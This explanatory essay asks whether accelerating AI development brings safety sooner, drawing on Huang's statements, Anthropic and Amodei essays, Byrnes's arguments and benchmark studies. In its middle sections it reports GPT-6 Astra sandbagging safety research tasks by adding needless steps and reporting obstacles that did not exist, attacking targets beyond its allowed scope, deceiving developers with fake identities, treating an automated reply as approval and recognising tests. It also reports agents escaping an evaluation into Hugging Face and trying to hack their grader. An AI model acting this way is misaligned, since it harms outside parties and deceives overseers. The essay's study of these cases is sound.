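# Does Faster AI Development Produce Safety Sooner?

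## What does it mean to say that faster AI development brings safety sooner?

Companies keep releasing more capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems, and the people who build and study those systems disagree about how this speed affects safety. Some hold that the quickest way to safe AI is to develop AI faster. Jensen Huang, the founder and chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, made this claim in an interview with the asset-management arm of Goldman Sachs. He said developers should accelerate AI as much as possible because "safety requires technology", and suggested that today's passenger cars are much safer than those of earlier generations because the technology has advanced. Huang gave the interview in or shortly before November 2023, when others were calling for a pause. A post on the technology forum Slashdot, *Nvidia CEO Huang Urges Faster AI Development* (2023), linked to it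 on 24 November.

His main example was ChatGPT, which OpenAI trains with reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare a model's answers, a second model learns to predict which answers they prefer, and developers adjust the first model towards answers that the second scores highly. Huang also named retrieval-augmented generation, in which a model draws on a defined set of documents when it answers, and physics-informed reinforcement learning, which ties a model to physical principles. Somebody had to invent each of these techniques before any product could benefit from it. On this view, safeguards are themselves technology, so anyone who wants more of them should want more technology.

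Huang has often repeated the claim since. In December 2025 he told the podcaster Joe Rogan that recent systems had become "100 times more capable" and that developers were putting the added power into reasoning and self-correction, as Ticong (2025) reported in *AI Is Becoming Safer, Not Scarier, Nvidia CEO Tells Joe Rogan*. He used the argument against his critics the next month, in the 8 January episode of the No Priors podcast, *NVIDIA's Jensen Huang on Reasoning Models, Robotics, and Refuting the "AI Bubble" Narrative* (2026). In remarks quoted by Gizmodo, he said that talk of the end of the world scares people away from the investments that would make AI safer.

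By September 2026, the heads of some leading AI companies were asking for a slower pace, while Huang's version of the claim had become stronger. On September 18, he called for AI to be developed "as fast as we can" in an interview with CBS News (*Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang calls for AI to be developed "as fast as we can"*, 2026). Ten days later, at a press conference in New York, a reporter asked whether developers should slow down their frontier models, the most capable systems of the day. Huang answered that they should accelerate the development of AI for safety. When the reporter objected that this was different from frontier models, Huang replied that it was the same, according to Kim (2026), in *젠슨 황 "한국 제조는 세계 최고…삼성·SK에 맡기는 것 확신"*.

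That exchange contains a step that the 2023 slogan leaves out. If safety requires technology, then developers should speed up the technology it requires. That reasoning supports speeding up all of AI only if the required technology is all of AI, or can't be developed without the rest.

Nvidia is the dominant supplier of the processors on which developers train and run AI models, as The Straits Times' *Nvidia CEO says he would cut off buyers who build unsafe AI* noted, so Huang can sell more chips as the industry grows. In Axios' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang*, the business professor Erik Gordon said that Huang is "talking his own book" but is also a genuine techno-optimist. Huang's financial interest is a good reason to examine his premises closely, but it does not show that they are false. People with no chips to sell had made several of the same arguments earlier. Grace (2022), in *Let's think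 about slowing down AI*, collected them from conversations among people who worry about AI, although she thought that slowing down was probably worth trying.

Huang said that a company that lacks confidence in a product's safety should not release it, and that a company that feels its development is becoming uncontrollable should pause, fix the problem and then continue (Business Today, *'If you're not confident... don't release it'*). Dina (2026), in *Huang said pace yourselves in August. Now he says 0%*, pointed out that going as fast as possible and never shipping too early are different claims. The first is about how quickly developers make systems more capable, and the second is about when customers get them. A system can do damage before it is released. Google confirmed in September 2026 that its Gemini model had accessed the systems of three real companies during a cybersecurity evaluation,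 after gaining internet access by accident, as Yeni Şafak's *Nvidia CEO urges AI development 'as fast as we can'* reported. Google said that the model halted the intrusions once it had identified the systems as real. Holding back a release would not have prevented the intrusions, because they happened during testing.

### Capability research, safety research and alignment

Capability research is work that lets AI systems do more, or do the same things better or more cheaply. Training a larger model is capability research, and so is finding a way to get the same result from fewer chips.

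Safety research is work that makes AI systems less likely to cause serious harm. It includes interpretability, the effort to work out what the computations inside a model do, and testing for dangerous abilities or behaviour before a system reaches the public. It also includes building safeguards, such as filters, monitors and sealed-off computing environments, and alignment, which means getting an AI system to pursue the goals its developers intend.

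Huang explains alignment in much the same way. He said in New York that it means getting results in a manner people consider appropriate, so one tells the system how to do a thing as well as what to do. In his example, which Kim (2026) reported in *젠슨 황 "AI는 애완 돌멩이보다 살아있지 않다…통제 벗어났다는 말은 과장"*, an AI system asked for full marks on an exam will first look for the answers, since finding them takes less effort than solving the problems. Huang meant this as reassurance that software that takes the shortest route has not escaped anyone's control. The example also illustrates why alignment takes work, since a system can get the high mark the examiner asked for without solving the problems, as the examiner wanted it to.

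One project can be both capability research and safety research. Huang relies on this when he asks whether automatic braking in a car is a capability or a safety feature. His favourite AI example is hallucination, in which a chatbot presents a false statement as fact. He argues that ChatGPT now hallucinates far less and that advances in frontier models made this possible. A chatbot that hallucinates less is more useful and less likely to mislead someone about a medicine. Other work is clearly one kind or the other. A cheaper chip lets developers train a stronger model but does nothing by itself to align it, while a better test for hidden dangerous behaviour may add no capability.

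People in this debate also use "safety" to refer to different harms. Most of Huang's examples concern reliability, such as accurate answers, steadier reasoning and brakes that engage. Many people who want slower development worry that frontier models are advancing faster than anyone's ability to control them. A system could become more accurate without becoming easier to control, so evidence about hallucinations is relevant to that worry only if accuracy and control improve together.

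### Two meanings of "sooner"

"Sooner" can mean at an earlier date. If researchers learn in 2032 instead of 2037 how to make a certain kind of AI safe, safety has come five years sooner. The word can also refer to the order of events, in which case safety comes soon enough if researchers learn how to prevent a danger before it arises.

Huang's comparison with cars supports the calendar reading. Better engineering made cars safer, and faster engineering would presumably have done so earlier. But people drove for decades, and many died, before seat belts became standard. Countries could absorb those losses and learn from the accidents. Someone who thinks an AI system might do irreversible damage will not accept the same order of events for AI. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, was concerned about this order when he urged leading developers in September 2026 to slow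 their capability gains so that safety research had time to mature.

Two more terms make the difference measurable. Safety knowledge is the accumulated results of safety research that make present and later systems less dangerous. The safety gap is the time between the arrival of a dangerous capability and the arrival of the safety knowledge needed to handle it.

In an example with invented numbers, at the present pace a dangerous capability would arrive in 8 years and adequate safety knowledge in 10.

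| Invented case | Dangerous capability arrives | Adequate safety knowledge arrives | Safety gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present pace | Year 8 | Year 10 | 2 years |
| Everything runs twice as fast | Year 4 | Year 5 | 1 year |
| Capability research and only part of the safety work run twice as fast | Year 4 | Year 7 | 3 years |

If everything runs twice as fast, speed helps on both readings. Safety knowledge comes five years earlier, and the gap shrinks from two years to one. The knowledge still comes late, because dividing both dates by the same number shortens the gap but cannot reverse the order.

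If only part of the safety work speeds up, the two readings lead to opposite conclusions. Safety knowledge arrives three years earlier, but the world spends three years instead of two with a danger it cannot handle. In this case, it is correct to say both that speed brought safety sooner and that it made things worse.

The date in the last row comes from splitting the ten years of safety work into two stretches, one after the other. One stretch is six years of work that goes twice as fast when AI development does, perhaps because it needs only better models and more computing power, so it shrinks to three years. The other stretch still takes four years, for a total of seven. It might consist of watching how systems behave over long use, training new researchers, or getting companies and governments to agree on a test.

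The same split gives a general rule. Let *C* be the time until the dangerous capability arrives at the present pace, *V* the time needed for the safety work that speeds up with development, and *F* the time needed for the safety work that doesn't. The gap at the present pace is *F* + *V* − *C*. When development runs *k* times as fast, with *k* greater than 1, the gap becomes *F* + (*V* − *C*)/*k*. Speed therefore narrows the gap only if *V* is larger than *C*, or equivalently, if the fixed work takes less time than the original gap. In the example, the fixed work takes four years and the original gap is two, so the gap widens. With the same original gap, two years of fixed work would leave the gap unchanged, and one year would shrink it to a year and a half. As *k* grows, the gap approaches *F*, and a gap that started above *F* never falls below it.

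Faster development can also cause safety knowledge to arrive after a dangerous capability instead of before it. Suppose that at the current speed the safety knowledge would arrive in year 8 and the capability in year 10, and that four of the eight years of safety work take the same time however fast development goes. At double speed, thehazardous capability arrives in year 5 and the safety knowledge in year 6, one year too late.

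The effect on safety depends on which work speeds up. If only safety work ran twice as fast in the original example, the safety knowledge would arrive in year 5, three years before the capability, which would still arrive in year 8. Speeding up protective technology relative to dangerous technology, instead of speeding up or slowing down everything, is called differential development. Grace counts shifting effort away from riskier research as one way of slowing dangerous AI, so asking only whether development should be faster or slower can be too coarse.

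The example is crude because real dangers and safety knowledge arrive gradually, and because the length of the gap does not measure everything that can go wrong during it. One year at double speed includes as many new systems as two years at ordinary speed. Whether that one year is less dangerous depends on whether danger builds up with time or with each step to a more capable system.

### The arguments behind the claim

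People give at least six different arguments that speed is good for safety, and a person can accept one of them and reject the rest.

| Argument | Premise it needs |
|---|---|
| Safety research needs capable systems to study. | Weaker systems and theory cannot teach researchers enough, and systems that can teach them arrive early enough for the lessons to be of use. |
| Capability progress brings safety with it. | The advances that let systems do more also reduce the harms that matter, at least as fast as they create new ones. |
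| AI will do the safety research. | AI systems become good and trustworthy enough at this work before they become too dangerous to use, and developers assign them to it. |
| Speed now avoids a jump later. | Slower development lets unused means such as computing power pile up, and a sudden release of them would be more dangerous than steady fast progress. |
| Delay is itself dangerous. | Waiting exposes people to harms that advanced AI could reduce, and those harms outweigh what the extra preparation would prevent. |
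| The careful developer must lead. | The developer in front really is more careful, can stay in front, and uses its position to make AI safer without driving its rivals to hurry. |

Huang mostly combines two views, that capability brings safety and that AI systems will do protective work themselves. The hallucination example belongs to the first. He made the second explicit in a London interview in October 2026, carried by The Straits Times, when he said that developers should accelerate monitoring technologies and that "AI is that monitor". He had already described to Rogan how powerful systems would check one another, much as cybersecurity defenders share fixes.

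The other arguments circulated among researchers well before that, and some versions did not require moving fast the whole time. Grace had heard people say that safety work is best done just before the dangerous system exists, so developers should get as close to it as possible and then stop. That plan depends on stopping as much as on speed. Others told her that early safety work is nearly useless, in which case delay does little harm but also little good. On sudden jumps, she reports the view that faster work now makes progress smoother and that smoothness matters more than the length of the period. She also reports the idea that progress now might force later progress to be slower. Her list includes the argument about delay as the hope that advanced AI would reduce other risks to humanity's survival by more than the risk it adds.

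These arguments bear on different parts of the invented example. If capable systems teach researchers what they need, or if AI does the research, then more of the safety work speeds up with capability and the fixed stretch is short. If capability itself brings safety, there may be little separate safety work to wait for. The worry about jumps concerns how abruptly the dangerous capability arrives, and the worry about delay concerns harms the example leaves out.

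The case for a careful leader depends on which developers reach advanced AI first. Grace attributes one version of it to the writer Scott Alexander, who argues that pressure to slow down would mainly restrain the United States and the most conscientious companies, so reckless developers would get there before them. Someone who holds this view could still welcome a slowdown that bound every developer equally. Huang's position is less compatible with such a slowdown, since he told CBS that development should go as fast as it can "irrespective of anybody else".

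## Does safety research need more capable AI to study?

Safety researchers can only run experiments on AI systems that exist. Some people conclude that faster capability research would help them, because it would give them better systems to study sooner. Spelled out, the argument has five steps:

1. Some dangerous failures appear only in capable systems.
2. Nobody can tell whether a safeguard works until they have tried it on the kind of system it will have to restrain.
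3. Safety work done long before such systems exist is therefore worth little.
4. Safety researchers should therefore do most of their work near the dangerous level, when they have something like the real thing in front of them.
5. Developers should therefore reach that level as fast as they can.

Someone can accept the first four steps and reject the fifth. In 2023, Anthropic defended the early steps as a reason for working with large models. In September 2026, its chief executive relied on much the same reasoning when he called for slower progress.

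### Why Anthropic wanted frontier models

Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (March 2023) starts from the view that people rarely make fast progress in science without close contact with what they study. Anthropic thought there were too many possible AI systems, failures and remedies to sort through by theory alone, and that researchers who tried might focus on problems that never arise and miss large ones that do.

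The essay grants that this does not by itself require the most advanced models, since researchers might learn what they need from small ones. Anthropic gave four reasons for thinking small models would not be enough. First, it expected that many of the most serious failures might arise only in systems near human level. Second, some safety methods work only on large models. In debate, AI systems argue opposite sides of a question so that a person can judge between them, which is of little use if the systems argue badly. In Constitutional AI, a model criticises and corrects answers according to written principles, so it has to understand those principles. Third, researchers needed to learn how safety methods change as models grow. Fourth, if large models turned out to be very dangerous, Anthropic expected that only work with large models could produce convincing evidence of it.

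Not all of this research requires the newest model. Researchers need a series of models to study how a method changes with scale, so older and weaker ones stay useful. Testing the claim about near-human systems does require the newest models, and in 2023 that claim was only a prediction. Anthropic also warned that if AI safety were essentially unsolvable, things might look fine until very powerful systems existed. That is a reason to study stronger models, but it also means that good behaviour in models just below the dangerous level would be weak evidence of how models behave at that level.

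Anthropic acknowledged that its position forced it into a difficult trade-off. Safety research that needs large models can speed up the technology it is meant to make safe, but a safety team that never works with a frontier model may learn too slowly. The company said it generally did not publish its capability research. It trained the first version of its model Claude in the spring of 2022 and prioritized safety research over public release, so for a while its researchers could study a capable model that the public did not have. The company released Claude once the gap between the model and the best public systems had narrowed.

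It is unclear whether a company can keep this up. Matuschak complained in a note on the essay, *Anthropic - Core Views on AI Safety*, that Anthropic had not discussed incentives, although its founders, funders and employees would all face strong ones to accelerate. A critical post that a commenter summarised on the Effective Altruism Forum, in *What could be more topical on the EAF*, makes the harsher claim that Anthropic's leaders repeatedly gave investors and staff the impression that the company would not push the frontier, and that it later released models it described as pushing the frontier, starting with Claude 3 Opus. If that account is right, Anthropic wanted access to frontier models and ended up helping to speed up their development.

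In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei (2026) wrote that slowing down had made little sense in 2023 because nobody could have said what to do with the extra time. Models then could not act coherently as agents, meaning systems that carry out tasks on their own, and were not capable of significant deception or cyberattacks. He compared using them to study alignment to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He called current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight" into how to build AI well and what can go wrong. He believes that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if developers spent it on alignment. According to Mint's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei explains why we must slow the pace* (2026), he would give more resources to operational excellence, alignment, interpretability, and testing and evaluation.

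So Amodei accepts that researchers learn more from capable systems, and he concludes that developers should now spend longer with the ones they have. His comparison with bacteria is about when a slowdown is useful, and it does not show that anyone needed to hurry in 2023. If developers had taken two years longer to build today's models, researchers would have learned just as much from them, but two years later. Amodei also has a stake in how people judge a slowdown in 2023, since his company was building frontier models at the time. And he did not treat early safety work as pointless. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he recalls joining an effort to understand AI's risks as early as 2016.

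### Failures that appeared in newer models

Anthropic predicted that some failures would appear only in more capable systems. Later evidence supports this prediction, and much of it comes from tests of GPT-6 Astra, a frontier model that OpenAI released in 2026.

Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reported on a test of Astra that the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, ran before the model's release. The test took place in a simulation and limited which software the model could attack. AISI looked for completed supply-chain attacks, which plant harmful code in software that other people rely on, against targets outside those limits. It had switched off the filters that normally block such activity in Astra. Of two earlier OpenAI models, GPT-5.5 never completed such an attack and GPT-5.6 Sol did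 so in 6.3% of its runs, while Astra's rate was 29.2%. Astra also created fake identities to deceive developers and used fake accounts to post comments disputing accurate security reviews.

AISI then rewrote the instructions to limit the scope to certain listed, local parts of the environment. Astra still occasionally completed an attack on a simulated internet target. It often asked for permission first, which the two older models never did, and received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement. Astra sometimes took this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated.

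A researcher who could test only GPT-5.5 would have recorded no completed attacks. But the percentages count only successes, so a model that tried and failed would score the same as one that never tried. OpenAI may also have trained the three models differently in ways unrelated to capability. The results fit the claim that some failures appear only in capable systems, but three models are too few to show that capability alone made the difference.

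OpenAI's researchers found another failure while using Astra for their own work. On safety and alignment tasks, the model added unnecessary steps, abandoned working solutions, and reported obstacles that did not exist or that it had caused itself. *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes the coding evaluation they built to check this. They gave Astra matched tasks framed as either safety research or capability research, and scored it against a checklist it could not see. Astra completed about 10% of the checklist items under the safety framing and about 16% under the capability framing. Adding an instruction to be careful widened the difference by half.

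According to Mowshowitz, the problem did not show up in GPT-5.6 Sol. He also quotes Marcus Williams, who said there was no evidence of a strategy behind it and that the model might treat such tasks as dubious without openly refusing them. OpenAI's monitoring did not flag the behaviour as misalignment, and in most of the sessions where researchers first noticed it, the model's written reasoning contained no obvious decision to underperform. This is a strong example of a failure that researchers could not have studied one model earlier.

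*Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (2026), by the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, reports that safety testers found that around half the time, Astra could also tell it was being tested. When they told it that someone was reading its written reasoning, it wrote down much less. Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026) notes that OpenAI's documentation for GPT-6.2 Astra reports more signs of test recognition than in its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra.

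Test recognition complicates the case for studying the most capable model available. A model that recognises a test may behave well only because of the test, so researchers can trust good results less. AISI named this as the main limitation of its results, since Astra might have acted differently after spotting signs of a simulation. A more capable model gives researchers more failures to study but also makes their tests less reliable.

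The examples also differ in how visible the problem was in the previous model. GPT-5.6 Sol completed out-of-scope attacks in a small share of runs, so a researcher who had only Sol could have started work on that problem. The underperformance on safety tasks apparently had no such early sign. AISI found information about earlier incidents valuable when it assessed Astra, but said that how to spot failures no prior model has shown is an "urgent and open technical question".

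The argument for hurrying towards the dangerous level of capability to study safety there is weaker whether failures develop gradually or suddenly. If they develop gradually, researchers can learn about them from weaker models, and early work is worth more than the argument allows. If they appear suddenly, models just short of the dangerous level will not reveal the most important ones, and researchers who go further will encounter them in a system that can do serious harm. The argument works best if the important failures appear late but still in systems that are safe to study.

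An incident in July 2026 suggests that this middle stretch may be short. Autonomous agents broke out of one of OpenAI's internal cybersecurity evaluations and into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and datasets. Amodei wrote that the agents attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the program that graded them. He thinks a more capable group of agents with similar misalignment could have caused catastrophic damage. Researchers learned a good deal from the incident, but they learned it because a test went wrong and harmed an outside organisation. Accidents of this kind become more damaging as models improve.

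### What has early safety work been worth?

Whether early safety work teaches little, rather than just less than late work, is partly a question of history. Nora Belrose, an AI researcher who opposed a pause, argued in *AI pause will likely backfire* (2023) that before OpenAI launched GPT-3 in 2020, people who worked on alignment had nothing like a general intelligence to experiment on. They did theoretical research, argued about philosophy online and ran occasional small experiments. Her main example is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which was at the forefront of this theoretical work and, she wrote, had since admitted that its efforts had utterly failed. She thought that some of the theory had done harm by spreading misleading ideas, and that a pause would bring back the same conditions.

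A commenter on the post replied that MIRI's failure does not show that the problem is easier than MIRI thought, because MIRI was never very likely to succeed if it was right about how hard alignment is. The commenter also questioned the progress that Belrose contrasted with MIRI's record. Training a chatbot on human feedback might only teach it to play a nicer character, without giving it the goals its developers intend.

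The reply is fair, but it doesn't show that the early theory was useful. On Belrose's account, researchers worked for years without a system to check their ideas against, and produced little that could be used on the models that eventually arrived. That is some evidence for the third step of the argument.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback, the method Huang cites as his example of safety through technology, suggests that safety research doesn't always need more capable AI. Anthropic wrote in 2023 that several of its newer projects would not have been possible without earlier work on the method, including Constitutional AI, evaluations written by AI systems, and automated red-teaming, in which AI systems search for ways to make a model misbehave. Work on one set of models had thus led to methods that Anthropic meant for more capable ones. All of this happened by March 2023, when,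 as Amodei later described it, models were too weak for a slowdown to be of much use.

People still argue about whether the method counts as safety research, since it also made chatbots much easier to sell. Belrose lists it among the advances that came once large models existed. She and Anthropic can both be right, because researchers needed a model that could learn from feedback but did not need one close to the dangerous level. On this evidence, having some system to test ideas on seems to matter a great deal, and having the most capable one seems to matter less.

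It is harder to say how long a given generation of models stays useful. Around the start of 2023, a commenter on an essay by the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes wrote that if machine learning had stayed at its 2007 level for 50 years, alignment researchers would at some point have run out of things to learn without better systems. The commenter thought the field was very far from that point. The models available to researchers have improved greatly since then.

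### Late work is no reason to hurry

*"Endgame safety" for AGI* (Byrnes, 2023) is about the kind of safety work that matters most to the argument. It defines "endgame safety" as everything that researchers couldn't or didn't do until the last moments before, or even after, people have AI powerful enough to get irreversibly out of control. (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, a system about as broadly capable as a person.) Byrnes agrees that this work is important and unavoidable. For example, nobody can check each line of an AGI's source code for dangerous bugs before the code exists.

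He denies that this is a reason to bring the endgame forward, since it will come eventually and researchers can do the endgame work then. He argues that making it arrive some years earlier is like having every alignment researcher hibernate for those years and then resume work. It would be better if they worked during those years and did the endgame work as well.

An example with invented numbers shows what his argument depends on. Suppose researchers gain 1 unit of safety knowledge in each early year and 5 in each late year, when they can study nearly dangerous systems. At the present pace, 8 early years and 2 late years remain before AI becomes dangerous.

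| Invented case | Early years | Late years | Dangerous level arrives | Knowledge by then | Knowledge if early work is worthless |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present pace | 8 | 2 | Year 10 | 18 | 10 |
| Twice as fast throughout | 4 | 1 | Year 5 | 9 | 5 |
| Twice as fast, then a long stay near the danger | 4 | 4 | Year 8 | 24 | 20 |
| Present pace, then a long stay near the danger | 8 | 4 | Year 12 | 28 | 20 |

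Going twice as fast throughout halves the knowledge researchers have when AI reaches the dangerous level. This is true even if early work is worthless, because the later years are shortened too. The plan Grace had heard from others, to get close to the dangerous level and then stop, does much better. In the example, it yields 24 units, compared with 18 at the present pace, even though AI reaches the dangerous level two years earlier.

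But the gain comes entirely from the long stay. With the same stay, an unhurried approach yields 28 units, or the same 20 as a hurried one if early work is worthless, so hurrying adds nothing to what researchers know when the danger arrives. The example assumes that the length of the stay does not depend on how quickly developers got there. People who worry about an overhang, a stock of unused computing power that could cause a sudden jump in capability, would dispute that.

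Byrnes doubts that developers would stay for long. He expects researchers in the endgame to have very little time, because if they don't deploy AGI soon, someone less careful probably will. He also expects delay to be harder to arrange then than now, since many powerful actors will see a sprint to AGI as feasible. If he is right, the third row of the table is likely to turn into the second, and the people who rushed to the edge to stop there will have given up early years of safety research without gaining more time later.

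More staff would not make up for the lost time. Byrnes points out that ten times as many people rarely finish a job ten times as fast, and that some of the work takes years however many people do it. Researchers have to clear up confused concepts, persuade others to accept counterintuitive ideas, build and debug tools, and train newcomers. Early findings can also help developers choose a safer kind of AI while they still have a choice. Once one route to AGI is well known and nearly complete, a safer alternative would struggle to catch up.

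Researchers may also see a failure without knowing how to fix it. Byrnes imagines a researcher who has an early AGI that reliably deceives people. The researcher may have no idea what to do, or may apply a patch that only makes the system better at not getting caught. The real remedy might be to abandon the design and start again, but there would be no time to do that. OpenAI's researchers faced a milder version of this problem with Astra, when they could measure the underperformance but weren't sure what caused it.

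Researchers face a small version of this choice when they decide what to tell one another. Byrnes says other alignment researchers ask him how he thinks future AGI will work, because the answers would help their safety research. He refuses to tell them, since any correct ideas might also speed up AGI's arrival. He would rather they worked on something else until somebody publishes the answer, or planned for each possible answer. A commenter objected that engineers cannot solve a problem they are not free to discuss. Secrecy does hinder safety work, and it hinders it more if most useful safety work depends on capability secrets. Byrnes thinks most of it doesn't, and he lists projects that researchers could pursue without them.

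Byrnes expected delay to become harder as AGI approached, but the behaviour of capable models has since helped persuade Amodei to call for a slower pace, which counts partly against Byrnes's prediction. Anthropic predicted in 2023 that evidence of danger would have to come from large models, and such evidence may make a long delay easier to agree on. So far, however, companies have adopted measures far smaller than the four-year delay in the example.

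### Access to capable models, and time with them

80,000 Hours points out that researchers could still study existing systems if developers stopped building more powerful ones tomorrow. The argument that safety research needs capable models to study supports giving researchers access to such models and enough time with them. Faster development gives researchers access to the next model sooner, but it also shortens the time before that model is replaced.

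Anthropic has tried a rule that keeps each new frontier model out of capability research for the first 14 days after it is trained. The rule does not cover work on safety, alignment or security, according to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* (2026), a sceptical blog post, so safety researchers get the model at once while one use that would speed up development is delayed. The post objects that Anthropic itself decides which work counts as safety work, and that outsiders can't check. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), the mathematician Olle Häggström dismissed the length of the wait as inadequate. Neither objection applies to the principle that a developer can give safety researchers a capable model without using it to build the next one sooner.

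Researchers outside the companies often lack access even to existing models, and faster capability research would not solve that problem. Amodei proposed that every frontier company take in independent evaluators and give them employee-level access, and Anthropic and OpenAI both committed to it. By December 2026, according to Mowshowitz's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), the companies were letting evaluators in but not giving them the full access they had promised, partly to protect their intellectual property.

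Faster AI development would help safety researchers if they had already learned most of what they can from current models and if the next models were still safe to study. Amodei's talk of an almost endless gold mine suggests that researchers are far from having learned most of it, and the break-in at Hugging Face is a reason to doubt that new models will remain safe to study for long.

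## Do advances in capability make AI safer, and does safety work speed up capability?

Huang's favourite example, the chatbot that invents fewer facts than it used to, illustrates a spillover, an effect of one kind of research on another. Developers worked on capability and made the chatbot somewhat safer as a result. Spillovers also run the other way, because methods researchers invent to make AI safer can make it more useful or easier to sell. If capability research also produces most safety progress, hurrying does little harm. But if safety research speeds up capability, some safety researchers may be widening the safety gap they are trying to close.

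### What improves as models improve

Some safety properties are close to plain competence. A model that misunderstands an instruction may delete the wrong files, and a more capable model misunderstands less often. It also gets facts right more often and copes better with typos and odd phrasing.

Other properties concern how a model uses its abilities, such as whether it tells users something unwelcome, refuses to help with a weapon or keeps to its operators' limits. These depend largely on what its training rewarded, and a more capable model could be better or worse at any of them.

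Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, tried to measure which properties come with capability. To give each model a single capability score, they took the results of 26 chat models on 12 ordinary tests, including school mathematics and medical exam questions, and rescaled them so that every test had the same average and spread. They then used principal component analysis to find the weighting of the tests that makes the models' totals differ most. A model's capability score is its total under that weighting. Meta's Llama-3 70B scored 4.58, and the tiny Qwen-1.5 0.5B scored −7.56. These scores accounted for about 71% of the variation in the chat models' test results.

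Next they calculated the rank correlation between the models' capability scores and their scores on safety benchmarks, which are standard tests of safety properties. They reversed scales where necessary so that a higher score always meant a safer model. If *n* models are ranked on both scores without ties, and *d* is the difference between a model's two ranks, the correlation is 1 − 6Σ*d*²/(*n*(*n*² − 1)). It is 1 if the two orders are identical, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and near 0 if they are unrelated. For example, if four models are in the same order on both lists except that the top two swap places, Σ*d*² is 2 and the correlation is 0.8.

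The capability tests correlated with one another at 0.68 on average, and Ren and colleagues treated anything below 0.4 as low. The safety benchmarks gave very different results.

| What a high score means | Benchmark | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| The model recognises everyday moral norms | ETHICS | 0.82 |
| It avoids common misconceptions | TruthfulQA | 0.81 |
| It gives answers of the kind people prefer | MT-Bench | 0.79 |
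| It copes with typos and misleading rewording | AdvGLUE | 0.66 |
| It shows less stereotyping | CrowS-Pairs | 0.29 |
| It resists prompts people wrote to get round its refusals | Human Jailbreaks | −0.31 |
| It commits fewer ethical violations in text adventure games | MACHIAVELLI | −0.53 |
| It does not just repeat the user's opinion | Sycophancy | −0.67 |
| It lacks knowledge that could help make biological weapons | WMDP, biosecurity | −0.88 |

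The top rows of the table support Huang. More capable models made fewer factual mistakes and were harder to confuse, and scores on around half of the study's safety benchmarks correlated closely with capability and training compute.

The pattern reverses lower down. Ren and colleagues cautiously suggest that this is because ETHICS tests whether a model can recognise wrongdoing, while MACHIAVELLI records what it does in a game where bad behaviour can be rewarded. The jailbreak correlation of −0.31 among 26 models could easily be chance, so it is best read as no sign that capability helped. The weapons result reflects a real hazard, but it follows almost directly from the design of the test, since models that know more about everything also know more dangerous biology.

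Even for a single property, the answer can depend on the measure used. A well-calibrated model is right 70% of the time when its stated confidence is 70%. Across language models, one common measure, the Brier score, correlated with accuracy at 0.96, while another, root mean squared calibration error, correlated at only 0.20. They differ because only part of the Brier score measures calibration. If *c* is the model's stated confidence and *p* is how often it is right at that confidence, the score averages (*c* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*), where lower is better and only the first term measures calibration.

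Suppose one model always claims 60% confidence and is right 60% of the time. It is perfectly calibrated and has a Brier score of 0.24, where lower is better. Another always claims 95% confidence and is right 90% of the time. It is overconfident, but its score of 0.0925 looks much better. A company could report the second model as an advance in calibration when the model is only more accurate.

Ren and colleagues call it "safetywashing" when someone presents a gain in capability as a gain in safety. They also conclude, partly in Huang's favour, that if a benchmark captures a real safety property and scores rise with capability, ordinary progress will probably improve that property. They say safety researchers should therefore spend their time on problems that will remain. But they don't conclude that overall risk falls, because the same progress makes models more useful to someone planning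 an attack.

These correlations compare different models at a single point in time, so they don't show what would happen if a developer made one model more capable and changed nothing else. Developers may give their strongest models more safety training, which would make capability look more helpful to safety than it is. The models also date from 2024 or earlier.

### Accuracy without honesty

Huang's hallucination example is about accuracy. Some of the same researchers later tested whether more accurate models are also more honest. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal et al., 2025) defines a lie as a statement that contradicts the model's belief and is made so that someone else will accept it. It defines a model's belief as the answer the model gives consistently when it isn't pressured to say something else.

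For each of 1,500 cases, the researchers asked the model about a fact in neutral terms and also gave it a task in which a false statement would be convenient, such as writing a press statement. If what the model said in the task contradicted its neutral answer, they counted it as a lie. If the model gave the same wrong answer both times, they counted it as inaccurate but honest.

Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power tended to be more accurate (a correlation of 0.87) but less honest (−0.60). Among ten leading models, the share of cases with a lie ranged from 27% for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63% for xAI's Grok 2. Ren and colleagues think such differences come from developers' design choices and fine-tuning, the further training that shapes a model's behaviour. They also found that simple interventions could make models more honest.

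So even if Huang is right about hallucinations, that doesn't show that models become more trustworthy. A chatbot's better knowledge helps someone who asks it a neutral question, but may not help someone who reads a press statement it wrote for a client.

### Do newer studies find the same pattern?

*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) collected results from 53 models on 56 benchmarks and used 48 of the benchmarks in its main analysis. Scores on tests of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour were more closely related to scores on capability tests than to scores on other tests of the same safety concept. For privacy and unsafe behaviour, the relation with capability was strongly negative, so more capable models tended to score as less safe.

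They also looked at why a supposed safety test might track capability. One bias question says that Maria and John often go to the gym together and asks who is strong, and the correct answer is that nobody can tell. A prejudiced model might choose John, but so might a model that reasons badly, so a rising score may show better reasoning and no change in prejudice. The test that includes this question is often the only measure of bias that companies report when they release a model.

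Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, studied models that act as agents. They measured capability with two tests of knowledge and reasoning. Capability correlated at 0.60 with success on customer-service tasks, but at −0.44 with avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios. When they expanded the sample from 21 models to 40, the correlation with avoiding blackmail and leaks weakened to −0.16, and the correlation with resisting jailbreaks rose from 0.08 to 0.34. Neither change was clearly distinguishable from chance, and Wang and colleagues call their analyses exploratory.

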